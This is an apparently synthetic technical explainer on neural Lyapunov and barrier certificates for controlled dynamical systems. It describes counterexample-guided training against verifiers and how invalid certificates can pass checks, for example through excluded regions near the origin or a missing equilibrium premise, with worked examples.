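# Neural safety certificates trained against verifiers, and how candidates pass without being valid

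## What stability and safety certificates prove

A neural certificate is a neural network that serves as a mathematical proof about a controlled machine. It assigns a number to every state the machine can be in, and if those numbers obey a few inequalities, the machine is stable or safe. Engineers train the network, then run a program that looks for states where the inequalities fail. Sometimes the network passes this check even though the claim is false. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller and a certificate for a wheeled vehicle that should settle onto a path, and reported a certified result. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) later found that the released code forces the steering to zero at the target state. The vehicle needs a non-zero input to stay there, so the target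 is not a resting point.

### States, controllers and equilibria

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot illustrates most of the terms used here. Its state x consists of the two numbers that determine what happens next, the angle θ from hanging straight down and the angular velocity θ̇ (a dot marks a rate of change over time). Its dynamics are the equation of motion, ml²θ̈ = −mgl sin θ − bθ̇ + u, with mass m, length l, gravity g, friction b and motor torque u. A controller is a function that reads the state and sets the torque. Once the controller is in the equation, the motion depends on the state alone, ẋ = f(x). Engineers call this combined system the closed loop. An equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0, so a system placed there stays there. With the motor off, the pendulum has one equilibrium hanging down and another balanced upright.

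Even this system has no convenient formula for θ as a function of time. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, uses energy instead. With the motor off, the pendulum's total energy changes at the rate −bθ̇², which is never positive. The pendulum loses energy whenever it moves, and at the top of a swing, where the loss is momentarily zero, gravity sets it moving again. We can therefore conclude that it must come to rest without computing its trajectory.

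A certificate generalises this method to systems with no convenient physical energy. Abate (2025) points out in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that programmers prove a program halts in the same way, by finding a quantity that falls at every step and has a minimum.

### The Lyapunov conditions

The certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function. By convention the coordinates place the target state at the origin, x = 0. Let D be a region around it. A smooth function V is a Lyapunov function on D if

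- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in D,
- V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state in D.

The product ∇V·f multiplies the slope of V by the system's velocity, giving the rate at which V changes as the system moves through x. For a discrete-time system, where the state jumps from x to F(x), the decrease condition becomes V(F(x)) − V(x) < 0. If V is only guaranteed not to increase, a system that starts close enough to the origin stays near it but may not converge to it.

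The three inequalities imply that a trajectory converges to the origin if it starts in a sublevel set {V ≤ c}, the set of states where V is at most c, that is bounded and lies wholly inside D. The trajectory stays in the set because V never increases along it. V also cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the band L ≤ V ≤ c, which is closed and bounded and does not contain the origin. On this band V̇, if continuous, has a largest value −m < 0. V would then decrease by at least m every second and fall below L after (c − L)/m seconds, which contradicts the trajectory staying in the band. So L = 0, and the trajectory converges to the origin because that is the only state in the set where V is zero.

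The theorem itself is sound. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, formalised a version of it for continuous, discrete and hybrid systems in Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step.

The sublevel set must lie inside D because nothing has been verified outside it. Let D be the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 and let V = x₁² + x₂²/4. A trajectory could start at (0.9, 0), where V = 0.81, and leave through the top edge at (0, 1), where V = 0.25, with V decreasing the whole way. Only the sets {V ≤ c} with c up to 0.25 fit inside the square. Wang and Fazlyab (2024), in *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, therefore verify separately that their function exceeds c along the whole boundary of the region. Discrete-time systems can cross the boundary in one step without landing on it, so Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026),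 in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, also require the next state to be inside the region.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. A verified sublevel set is an inner estimate of this region, often a conservative one.

One of Tedrake's examples is small enough to check by hand. Let ẋ = −x + x³ and V(x) = x². The origin is an equilibrium, since f(0) = 0, and x² is zero there and positive elsewhere. The rate of change is

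V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, zero at ±1 and positive beyond. The set {V ≤ c} is the interval |x| ≤ √c, so for every c below 1 it is a region of guaranteed convergence, and together these intervals fill everything between −1 and 1. Here the estimate is exact: the points ±1 are equilibria themselves, and a system that starts further out runs away.

### Barrier certificates

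A Lyapunov function shows where the system ends up. On its own it does not rule out a crash on the way, since, as Chang and colleagues note, the state can wander far off before it returns. Safety has its own certificate, a function B whose zero level separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. In the sign convention of Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, the conditions are

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state in the initial set,
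- B(x) < 0 at every state in the unsafe set,
- Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x) > 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

To reach the unsafe set, a trajectory would have to take B from non-negative to negative through zero, but B is increasing along trajectories wherever it equals zero. In discrete time the state can jump across the zero level without landing on it, so the last condition must require B(F(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0. Both arguments apply to trajectories that stay in the domain where the conditions hold. Many authors reverse the signs. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), for example, makes the function negative on the safe side to emphasize the similarity to Lyapunov functions. Sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function supply barriers because trajectories cannot leave them.

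In the LLM2Cert system, a language model proposes certificates and other programs try to prove them. In its worked example, the initial set is a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), and the proposed barrier is B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Two of the conditions can be checked with geometry alone. On the initial disc, B is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The unsafe disc comes no closer to the origin than about 1.83, so B is below −2.3 throughout it. The remaining condition, that the dynamics push inward everywhere on the unit circle, is the hard one to prove.

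### The premise that the origin is an equilibrium

The Lyapunov theorem also requires f(0) = 0, which is not one of the three inequalities. Dawson and colleagues define a Lyapunov function by conditions on V and its derivative and mention the equilibrium only in the theorem, so a programmer who implements the definition can easily forget this requirement. The target is usually placed at the origin, which makes this worse by suggesting that the origin is an equilibrium by definition, when that depends on the controller.

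If a pendulum's target position is horizontal, the motor must supply a torque of exactly mgl to hold the arm against gravity. A network without constant terms, and with activations that send zero to zero, outputs zero at the origin whatever its weights are, so the arm drops. The path-following code makes this mistake, though the same network design is fine for balancing a pendulum upright, where the required torque is zero. Li and colleagues also tested the checkpoints that Wang and Fazlyab had released and found that none of them met the premise. On the double integrator, a model of a frictionless cart pushed along a line, the controller outputs 0.3733 at the origin, where only zero would leave the cart at rest. Such a controller may still bring the cart close to the target, but that is a weaker claim than convergence to it.

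Adding a constant push to the scalar example shows how a check can miss this error. With ẋ = −x + x³ + 0.1, the origin is no longer an equilibrium, and trajectories that start anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.9 settle at about 0.101. For V = x² the rate of change is −2x²(1 − x²) + 0.2x, so within |x| ≤ 0.9 the decrease condition fails only from 0 to about 0.101. Checking every non-zero state would catch this. For continuous dynamics, such a check always catches a false equilibrium, because a system that moves off the origin must raise V from zero. But many tools skip a small region around the origin, which *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) describes as common practice, and a check that skipped |x| < 0.11 would find nothing wrong here. That framework assumes that the origin is an equilibrium where the control law is zero. Li and colleagues instead enforce the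 equilibrium through the controller's structure. They subtract the controller network's output at the target and add a constant, so that the controller produces the correct input there for any weights.

### What samples and verifiers can establish

The conditions must hold at every one of the infinitely many states in a region, but training samples only some of them. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) explains that a training loss of zero means the inequalities hold at the training samples, and that the rest of the domain still needs checking. Even many samples can miss a violation. In the earlier example, ẋ = −x + x³, V̇ is positive on about a thousandth of the interval |x| ≤ 1.001, so a thousand random samples have a 37% chance of missing every violation and wrongly suggesting that V̇ is negative at every non-zero state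 there. Checking a grid of samples can prove the condition if there is a bound on how much V̇ changes between neighbouring points, but the proof then depends on that bound, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Simulated trajectories can also fail to reveal an invalid certificate. For a drone model with twelve state variables, Li and colleagues ran more than a million simulations from inside their estimated region of attraction, and all of them converged. Yet longer runs of gradient ascent, a search that follows the slope towards larger violations, could often still find states where the Lyapunov inequality failed. The controller may well be stable, but the function was not a valid proof of its stability. Gradient ascent is a heuristic search, so failing to find a violation does not prove the function valid either.

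A verifier checks claims over whole regions at once. It is sound if every claim it reports as verified is true, and complete if it eventually settles every claim, true or false. Interval arithmetic on the scalar example shows the difference. To prove that V̇ is negative for x between 0.5 and 0.9, one needs 2x² − 2x⁴ > 0. The first term is at least 0.5 and the second at most 1.32, so the difference is at least −0.82. That bound is correct but too loose to prove or refute the claim, so a sound verifier relying on it has to answer "unknown". Splitting the interval at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 and repeating the calculation on each piece gives five positive lower bounds, which proves the claim. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN uses a similar method with much tighter bounds. In their tutorial on it, Li and colleagues call a single pass of bounds incomplete and the version that keeps splitting complete,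 though the splitting version can still reach a time limit without an answer.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) take the negation of a condition and search for a state that satisfies it. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds. In the LLM2Cert example, the solvers settled both geometric conditions and the limits on the control input this way. The condition on the unit circle contains a cosine, which only one of the solvers could handle on an unbounded plane, and that solver timed out after 30 seconds. A proof in Lean later showed that the condition is true, because B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

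### Spurious passes and spurious counterexamples

A verifier can report a violation that doesn't exist or miss one that does. In the first case, the state it returns is called a spurious counterexample, because the inequality actually holds there. Some solvers use a small numerical tolerance and flag states that come within that tolerance of violating the inequality. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) explains that spurious counterexamples are especially likely near the equilibrium, because both sides of the inequality shrink to zero there. They waste time and can cause a valid certificate to be rejected, but they don't make a false claim look proved. Chang and colleagues add such states to the training data.

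A candidate is a trained network proposed as a certificate. A spurious pass occurs when a verifier accepts a candidate but the claim people take the candidate to prove is false or unproved. This can happen even with a sound verifier, because soundness guarantees only that the formula the verifier accepts is true. That formula may leave out states, omit a premise such as f(0) = 0, or describe a slightly different system from the real one.

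Cao and colleagues ran five existing methods on 51 benchmark systems, and at least one method succeeded on 19 of them under the conditions in its own paper. When they rechecked those certificates against the exact conditions, with no excluded region and no tolerance, successes on only 11 systems held up. The other certificates are not necessarily false. For four of them, the recheck neither proved nor refuted the condition, and four more, all from one method based on polynomials, failed a strict recheck of their algebraic proofs.

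## 2018–2020: Training networks against a counterexample finder

Gradient descent can make a network satisfy the Lyapunov inequalities at a few hundred sample states, but the inequalities must hold at every state in a region. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried two ways to ensure this. One built part of the proof into the network's structure and checked the rest on a fine grid. The other, counterexample-guided training, used a solver to search the whole region for violations and trained the network on those it found.

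### Network structure and a grid check

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, worked with discrete-time systems that already have a controller. Their candidate is V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ, which is never negative and is zero only where every output is zero. To ensure this happens only at the origin, they omit bias terms, use activations that are zero only at zero, and give each weight matrix a block of the form GᵀG + εI. With ε positive, that block is invertible for any G, so no layer can turn a non-zero input into zero. V is therefore positive away from the origin for any weights.

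Richards and colleagues have to check the decrease condition numerically. They evaluate ΔV(x), the change in V over one time step, on a grid fine enough that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and they use a bound L on how steeply ΔV can vary. If ΔV < −Lτ at a grid point, then ΔV is negative at every state within τ of it, because ΔV can rise by at most Lτ over that distance. States right next to the origin cannot meet this margin, because ΔV is zero at the origin.

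Training enlarges the region that passes. The program starts from a sublevel set {V ≤ c} that meets the grid condition, samples states from a somewhat larger sublevel set, and simulates each for a fixed number of steps. It labels states that end up inside {V ≤ c} "safe". The network then trains to put the safe states inside its level set and the others outside, with a penalty wherever ΔV is positive at a safe state. The program then looks for the largest c that now passes, and repeats the process. On a simulated pendulum with limited motor torque, the certified set grew to cover most of the true region of attraction, and fitted it better than the quadratic and polynomial functions used for comparison. The growth was uneven and is not guaranteed in general.

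The grid condition is stricter than the original one, and satisfying it amounts to a proof if L is correct. Chang and colleagues later described this work as validating relaxed conditions by sampling, which understates it. The drawback is the size of the grid.

### The loop in Neural Lyapunov Control

A solver can replace the grid, and the counterexamples it finds can guide training. Control researchers had already used this kind of loop to find polynomial Lyapunov functions, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge in the *Appendices to the Neural Lyapunov Control paper*. The paper's version uses a neural network and trains the controller and certificate together.

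The training loss, which they call the Lyapunov risk, adds up the violations at N sample states:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²

The first term is positive where V is negative, the second where V is rising, and the last if V is not zero at the origin. Every true Lyapunov function has a risk of zero. But a function with a risk of zero may not be a Lyapunov function, even if the samples cover the whole region, because the function that is zero everywhere also has a risk of zero.

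Chang and colleagues start the certificate's weights at random but start the controller from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), because a random controller is rarely a useful starting point. LQR is a standard method that approximates the dynamics near the target by a linear system and computes the linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the controller and the certificate together. The certificate uses smooth tanh activations because the verifier needs a formula for V̇.

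Once training has converged, the program writes down the negation of what it wants to prove:

‖x‖² ≥ ε and ( V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0 )

Any state in the region that satisfies this formula is a counterexample. The condition on ‖x‖ leaves out a small ball around the origin, where numerical errors would dominate the calculation. The program passes the formula to dReal, an SMT solver that handles sines, exponentials and tanh. If dReal returns a state, the program adds it to the samples and trains again. The state needs no label, since the risk is computed from V and V̇ at that state. The loop stops when dReal proves that the formula has no solution.

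### One loop by hand

Take the scalar system from before and add a control input, ẋ = −x + x³ + u, with the controller u = −kx. Keep V = x² fixed, so that k is the only number to train, and let the region be |x| ≤ 2. Then

V̇ = 2x(−x + x³ − kx) = 2x²(x² − 1 − k).

Training starts at k = 0, with all samples in |x| ≤ 0.9. There x² − 1 is negative, so V̇ is never positive and the risk is zero. Its gradient is also zero, so more training on these samples would change nothing.

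The verifier now searches 0 < |x| ≤ 2 for a state with V̇ ≥ 0. Every state with |x| ≥ 1 qualifies. Suppose it returns x = 2, where V rises at a rate of 2 · 4 · 3 = 24. With this state in the data, the risk gains the term max(0, 8(3 − k))/N, and gradient descent raises k until the term disappears at k = 3. V̇ is then zero at x = 2, so the risk is zero, but the verifier requires a strict decrease and can return x = 2 again. For any k above 3, x² − 1 − k is negative on the whole region, so the formula has no solution and the loop ends with a correct proof. A gradient step that overshoots slightly is enough to push k above 3, as is an offset in the loss that penalises V̇ > −0.01 instead of V̇ > 0.

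Starting from LQR would have helped only a little, because LQR uses a linear approximation that drops the x³ term that makes the system diverge. If the cost weighs the squared state and squared input equally, LQR gives k = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, and V then decreases only where |x| < 1.19.

The choice of counterexample also affects whether training finishes. Suppose the verifier always returned the midpoint of the violating states on the positive side. The first counterexample would be x = 1.5, which training can fix with k = 1.25. The next would be 1.75, then 1.875, and so on, and k would approach 3 without reaching it. With an offset of 0.01 in the loss, the same sequence would end after about eleven rounds.

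### Delta-completeness and false alarms

No solver can exactly decide every formula that contains sines and exponentials, so dReal uses a one-sided tolerance δ. It always reports either that the formula has no solution or that some state satisfies a slightly weakened version, in which, roughly, V̇ ≥ 0 becomes V̇ ≥ −δ. This property is called delta-completeness. A counterexample may therefore be false, but a "no solution" answer is exact for the original formula, and the stopping rule depends only on that answer.

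In the scalar example, let k = 3.001 and δ = 0.01. The candidate is valid, since V falls at a rate of 0.008 at x = 2. But that rate is within the tolerance, so the solver may return x = 2 as a false alarm. The program then adds x = 2 to the samples, where its Lyapunov risk is zero because the loss uses the true value of V̇.

Since the false alarm leaves the risk unchanged, training may produce the same candidate again and trigger the same false alarm. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis*, note that such a loop may never end even though the candidate is valid. In this example, an offset larger than the tolerance prevents the loop. With an offset of 0.1, training raises k to 3.0125, where V falls at a rate of 0.1 at x = 2, fast enough that the solver no longer raises the false alarm.

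Loosening the conditions is a riskier way to avoid false alarms. For a hovering ducted fan and a balancing robot made of linked rods, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. In those cases, dReal proved a weaker statement than the formula above.

### Enlarging the region of attraction

A valid certificate may still prove very little, because only sublevel sets that fit inside the region count. If V rises slowly in one direction, its sublevel sets are long and thin, and they hit the edge of the region early. Chang and colleagues therefore add a term to the risk that is meant to control how fast V rises with distance from the origin:

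(1/N) Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ‖ − αV(xᵢ) )

In the term as printed, the distance ‖xᵢ‖ does not depend on the weights, so minimising the term only rewards high values of V at the samples. A final tanh caps V at 1, so most of the gain comes from states where V is still low. The term also lets a candidate lower the total loss while violating an inequality somewhere, and the verifier must catch the violation.

For the inverted pendulum, Chang and colleagues report a certificate valid for all states with ‖x‖ ≤ 6. LQR on the linearised system gave an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1, and a polynomial method gave one with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. Across their examples, they report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than LQR's.

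### Exact solvers and clouds of counterexamples

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) aims for a training loop without false alarms or an excluded ball around the origin, and in return gives up controllers and non-polynomial dynamics. With polynomial dynamics and squares as activations, V and V̇ are also polynomials, and the solver Z3 can in principle decide any polynomial inequality exactly. The check leaves out only the origin, where V(0) = 0 because the network has no constant terms. The loss includes an offset of 0.01 and a small reward for satisfying the inequalities by more than that, so training keeps improving the candidate after the last violation has gone.

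Their worked example is ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y on a disc of radius 100. This system converges to the origin from everywhere, yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. A calculation with V = x² + cy² shows why the size of the disc matters. The rate of change is

V̇ = 2x²(y − 1) − 2cy²,

and for y > 1 the first term is positive. Since (y − 1)/y² is at most 1/4, reached at y = 2, and x² is below 10,000 for any such state on the disc, c = 2,500 is enough to make V̇ negative everywhere except at the origin. For a disc of radius R, c has to be about R²/4, so no single value works on the whole plane.

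Samples alone would have trouble finding that threshold. At c = 2,000, V̇ is positive only in two slivers around y = 2 where |x| exceeds 89, which make up about a thousandth of the disc. A few hundred random samples would probably miss both slivers, but Z3 cannot miss them. In the run that Abate and colleagues show, a network with two hidden neurons passes in the third round, after two counterexamples. A network of this size took 3.7 seconds at radius 100 and 48 seconds at radius 200, but timed out at radius 500, where a network with fifty hidden neurons succeeded in 12 seconds.

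Training on a single counterexample can change the function just enough to fix that state, and the solver then returns another counterexample next to it. Abate and colleagues therefore add 20 random states from the neighbourhood of each counterexample. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020), from the same year, applies the loop to barrier certificates and also follows the gradient from each of these added states towards larger violations. In the scalar example at k = 0, this would move the counterexample from x = 1.5 directly to x = 2, where the violation is largest in the region, so the loop would not have to go through a sequence of midpoints. Both methods are heuristic, but they only choose training data, so they cannot invalidate a pass.

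Abate and colleagues also compared their loop with Neural Lyapunov Control on four polynomial systems. Their loop succeeded on regions of radius 100 to 1,000 in 0.3 to 33 seconds. Neural Lyapunov Control took 5 to 54 seconds on regions of radius 1, with a ball of radius 0.1 left out, and timed out on larger regions. These systems suit Z3, an exact polynomial solver that could not have handled the sine in the pendulum's dynamics.

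The comparison also covers only states without negative coordinates. In one of the four systems, ż = −z − 1.5y, so a trajectory with z = 0 and y > 0 leaves that set immediately. For such a system, a decrease inside the set does not by itself prove convergence.

### System sizes and run times

The table shows what these loops could handle at the time. The Lyapunov rows are from Chang and colleagues, who also trained a controller. They give no unit for their times, which are presumably in seconds. The barrier rows are from Peruffo and colleagues, whose times are in seconds on a laptop.

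| System | State variables | Certificate | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Lyapunov | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | Lyapunov | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | Lyapunov | 6,000 | 458 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | Lyapunov | 1,455 | 51 |
| Linear system | 4 | Barrier | 76.8 | 0.2 |
| Linear system | 6 | Barrier | 74.9 | 1.3 |
| Linear system | 8 | Barrier | 95.8 | 74.6 |

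The barrier rows come from nearly the easiest possible systems, with linear dynamics and a two-neuron network that computes a linear function. Even so, going from six variables to eight made verification take 57 times as long, while training took only about a quarter longer.

### The FOSSIL tool

The Oxford group behind the loops with Z3 turned them into a tool, *FOSSIL* (2021). The user specifies the equations, the region, the size of the network and the solver, and the program runs the loop until it finds a proof or stops without one. Between training and verification, it rounds the network's coefficients, because solvers handle numbers like 0.00000001 poorly. Edwards and colleagues point out that the rounding is harmless because it comes before the check, so the proof applies to the rounded function that the user receives.

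The second version of Fossil can also train controllers, and it covers discrete-time systems and combined goals such as reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) reports that the success rate on one barrier benchmark rose from 10% with the old version to 100% with the new one. For controllers, it adds a term to the loss that does not depend on the certificate and rewards motion pointing back towards the origin. On six control problems with ten runs each, this term raised the success rate from 80% to 97% and cut the average time from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds.

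Users of FOSSIL's Python interface have to write the dynamics twice, once for training and once in symbolic form for the solver. If the two versions differ by mistake, the solver's proof applies only to the symbolic version.

FOSSIL became a common benchmark for later methods, but the solvers remained its bottleneck. *Fossil 2.0*, a journal paper on the same version (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2026), still reports results for systems with at most eight state variables.

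### What the loop rewards

The loop worked by hand kept V fixed, but training can also adjust it. If V = px², with p starting at 1, the counterexample x = 2 adds 8p(3 − k) to the sum of violations. Training can lower this by raising k, which improves the controller, or by shrinking p, which only flattens V. At the start, a small change in p has three times the effect of an equal change in k. Small gradient steps keep (3 − k)² − p² at its initial value of 8, so p reaches zero when k is only about 0.17. The risk is then zero because V is zero everywhere, but the system still diverges when started at x = 2.

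The verifier rejects this candidate because its formula counts V(x) ≤ 0 as a violation. If the formula used V(x) < 0 and V̇(x) > 0 instead, the flat function would pass. Even with the correct formula, training on the plain Lyapunov risk can't fix the candidate, since the risk is zero at every counterexample the verifier returns. An offset helps here too, because once V becomes too flat, the ordinary samples also fall short of the required margin and push p back up.

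The loop accepts the first candidate for which the formula has no solution. That candidate may be a valid certificate or an invalid one whose violations all fall outside the formula, and nothing in the loss favours valid certificates. The verifier cannot report violations outside the formula, so they never enter the data as counterexamples and affect the weights only if a random sample happens to land on one.

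Peruffo and colleagues saw a version of this during training. A barrier certificate's condition on the rate of change applies only at the zero level, and their loss tested it at samples in a narrow band around that level. Training often lowered the loss by producing a candidate with no samples in the band, however wide the band was. They fixed this by rewarding samples that lie in the band and satisfy the condition, instead of penalising those that violate it.

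The formula in Neural Lyapunov Control also omits V(0) = 0. The risk includes V(0)² only as a penalty, which training can leave above zero to reduce the other terms. With the pendulum weights printed in the appendices, V(0) is about 0.21, so the published function does not meet the definition of a Lyapunov function. Subtracting V(0) would fix this if V is larger at every other state, which the formula does not test. The omission matters little in practice because adding a constant to V leaves V̇ unchanged, and the decrease condition still ensures that every trajectory starting in a sublevel set inside the region enters the small ball around the origin.

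The formula also omits the condition f(0) = 0, and no choice of constant can fix that. Without this condition, the path-following vehicle could pass the check with a controller that does not hold it at its target.

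## The region left out of the check, and what can go wrong inside it

*Neural Lyapunov Control* leaves a ball of radius ρ = √ε around the origin out of its check. Stability concerns behavior near the origin, so the check skips the states that matter most for stability. Chang and colleagues argue that this omission is harmless, and many later methods make the same omission. Their argument is partly right, and a short derivation shows which part.

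### Why solvers struggle near the equilibrium

V and V̇ are both zero at the equilibrium and tiny close to it. In the constructed example ẋ = −x, V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function with V̇ = −2x². With a tolerance of 0.01, the value that Chang and colleagues used, dReal may still flag any state where V̇ is above −0.01, which here means any state with |x| below about 0.07. A smaller tolerance shrinks this interval but never removes it. Double-precision arithmetic also rounds x² to zero at x = 10⁻¹⁷⁰ (underflow), so V(x) ≤ 0 appears to be true there. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) likewise warns that numerical artifacts near the origin can give V or V̇ the wrong sign.

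Some of the violations the solver reports are real, however. A trained network rarely has its minimum exactly at the origin. Suppose the network has learned V = (x − 0.01)² for the same system. Then V̇ = −2x(x − 0.01), which is positive between 0 and 0.01. The solver correctly rejects V because it is not a Lyapunov function, even though the system is stable.

The same thing happens with more state variables. Let g be the gradient of V at the origin, and let the dynamics there be approximately Ax. Then V̇ is approximately g·Ax, which changes sign when x is replaced by −x. Unless g·Ax is zero for every x, V rises at some states arbitrarily close to the origin. Ordinary networks have this problem. A network like that of Richards and colleagues avoids it because it is a sum of squares that are all zero at the origin, so g = 0. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability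 Guarantees* (Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the origin is asymptotically stable, then for any neighbourhood of the origin, however small, some network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions everywhere outside it. The approximation argument in the proof does not extend to the origin itself.

Leaving a ball out of the check makes sense because the solver would otherwise reject nearly every ordinary network, including many whose only fault is a slightly misplaced minimum.

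### The argument that exclusion is harmless

Chang and colleagues argue that the ball can be left out because states inside it correspond to "physically insignificant" disturbances, and because excluding them does not affect the level sets and regions of attraction outside it. They add that the choice of ε does not affect the stability guarantee for the final design.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) lists excluding a region around the origin as one of two usual ways to relax the conditions there, the other being a small tolerance on the inequality. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* attributes the exclusion to how dReal works internally and notes that the exact solver Z3 does not need it. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026), which studies systems that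 switch between several sets of dynamics, also excludes a ball and again cites underflow. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* leaves out a small neighbourhood even though it uses an optimisation program instead of an SMT solver. It is more cautious about the result, stating that the check "does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin".

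Whether the disturbances are insignificant depends on the size of the ball. Chang and colleagues trained with ε = 0.25, a radius of 0.5, then verified the trained candidates again with smaller balls. The final radius was 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other three systems. They require the radius to be far smaller than both 1 and the size of the region. For the pendulum, 0.2 radians is about 11 degrees from upright. The vehicle follows a circle of radius 1, and its ball includes distance errors of up to a tenth of that radius. The two-link robot's region has a radius of only 0.5, so the final ball is a fifth as wide as the region, and the training ball would have filled it.

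These balls fill only about 0.1% of the region's volume for the pendulum and 0.16% for the robot. But an engineer who wants to know how close a machine gets to its target cares about distance, and 11 degrees is easy to see.

### What the check proves

Let M be the largest value of V on the ball, including its surface. Let c be a level above M whose sublevel set {V ≤ c} is bounded and lies inside the checked region D.

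No trajectory can leave this set. V is at most M inside the ball, so every state with V = c lies outside it, where the check guarantees that V is falling.

Along trajectories in the set, V also falls to M in finite time, because the state is outside the ball as long as V is above M, and the argument behind the Lyapunov theorem applies there. V cannot rise above M afterwards, because it would have to do so at a state outside the ball or on its surface, where V is falling.

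Because the ball is excluded, the same argument stops at V = M instead of continuing down to V = 0. Level sets below M can pass through the ball, where the check gives no information about which way the system moves. A trajectory may cross such a level set outwards, so the sublevel set need not be invariant (an invariant set is one that trajectories never leave). The check does rule out a trajectory staying outside the ball forever, since V would then keep falling indefinitely at a minimum rate. A trajectory must therefore return to the ball every time it leaves.

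The claim that exclusion leaves outer level sets unaffected is therefore correct for levels above M. This is enough for safety, since such a sublevel set still works as a barrier. Calling the set a region of attraction is a stronger claim. Chang and colleagues define a region of attraction as a set that the system never leaves, but they state the definition for a system that is already asymptotically stable at the origin. The check supports the claim that the system never leaves the set, but asymptotic stability remains an assumption.

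*A General Framework* makes a similar point about its reach-while-avoid certificate, which proves that trajectories reach a goal set without entering an unsafe one. The decrease condition does not apply inside the goal set, so trajectories may leave it again and even become unsafe later. To prove that they stay nearby, the framework can extend the decrease condition inwards, down to a sublevel set that fits inside the area where the system should stay, or train a separate barrier certificate around the goal. A standard Lyapunov check likewise does not test the decrease condition inside the excluded ball, and it includes neither of these additions.

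### An unstable target that passes

The following example is constructed. Let

ẋ = x(r² − x²), with r = 0.05,

let V = x², and exclude the ball |x| < 0.1. The origin is an equilibrium, and V is zero there and positive elsewhere. Its rate of change is

V̇ = 2x²(r² − x²),

which is negative wherever |x| > 0.05. In the checked region it is never above −0.00015, so the check passes, and the proof of the checked formula is correct.

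The origin is nevertheless unstable. A state between 0 and 0.05 moves away from the origin, and every trajectory that does not start at exactly zero settles at 0.05 or −0.05. Here M is 0.01, so by the derivation above, trajectories end up in |x| ≤ 0.1, which is true. A pass is usually taken to mean that trajectories converge to the origin, which is false here.

Simulation could easily miss this because the state grows by only 0.25% per second near zero. A run that starts at 0.001 needs about 20 minutes of simulated time to reach 0.02. If the same outward drift were combined with a rotation in two dimensions, the machine would circle its target forever at a distance of 0.05.

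### A small ball with a long level set

In the first example the final error is smaller than the ball, but it can also be much larger, because the proof bounds V rather than the distance from the origin. As a second constructed example, let V = x₁² + 100x₂² and exclude a ball of radius 0.1. The largest value of V on the ball is M = 100 × 0.1² = 1, at the points (0, ±0.1). The set {V ≤ 1} is an ellipse that extends to |x₁| = 1, so the proof allows the system to stay as far as 1 from the origin, ten times the radius of the excluded ball.

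For any quadratic function V = xᵀPx, the set {V ≤ M} extends to a distance of ρ√(λmax/λmin) from the origin, where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. Here λmax/λmin is 100, so the set extends to 10ρ.

A system can use almost all of this room. Consider the constructed dynamics

ẋ₁ = 10x₂ + kx₁
ẋ₂ = −x₁/10 + kx₂

where k = −0.001 outside the ball and k = 100(0.01 − ‖x‖²) − 0.001 inside it. The terms without k carry the state around an ellipse on which V is constant, once every 2π seconds. The terms with k change V at the rate V̇ = 2kV. Outside the ball V slowly falls, so the check passes. Near the centre of the ball k is close to 1, and V rises quickly. The gains inside the ball balance the losses outside when the ellipse extends to |x₁| ≈ 0.96, and the system settles into that loop. It swings out to 0.96 on each side in every cycle and spends about 2% of its time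 in the ball.

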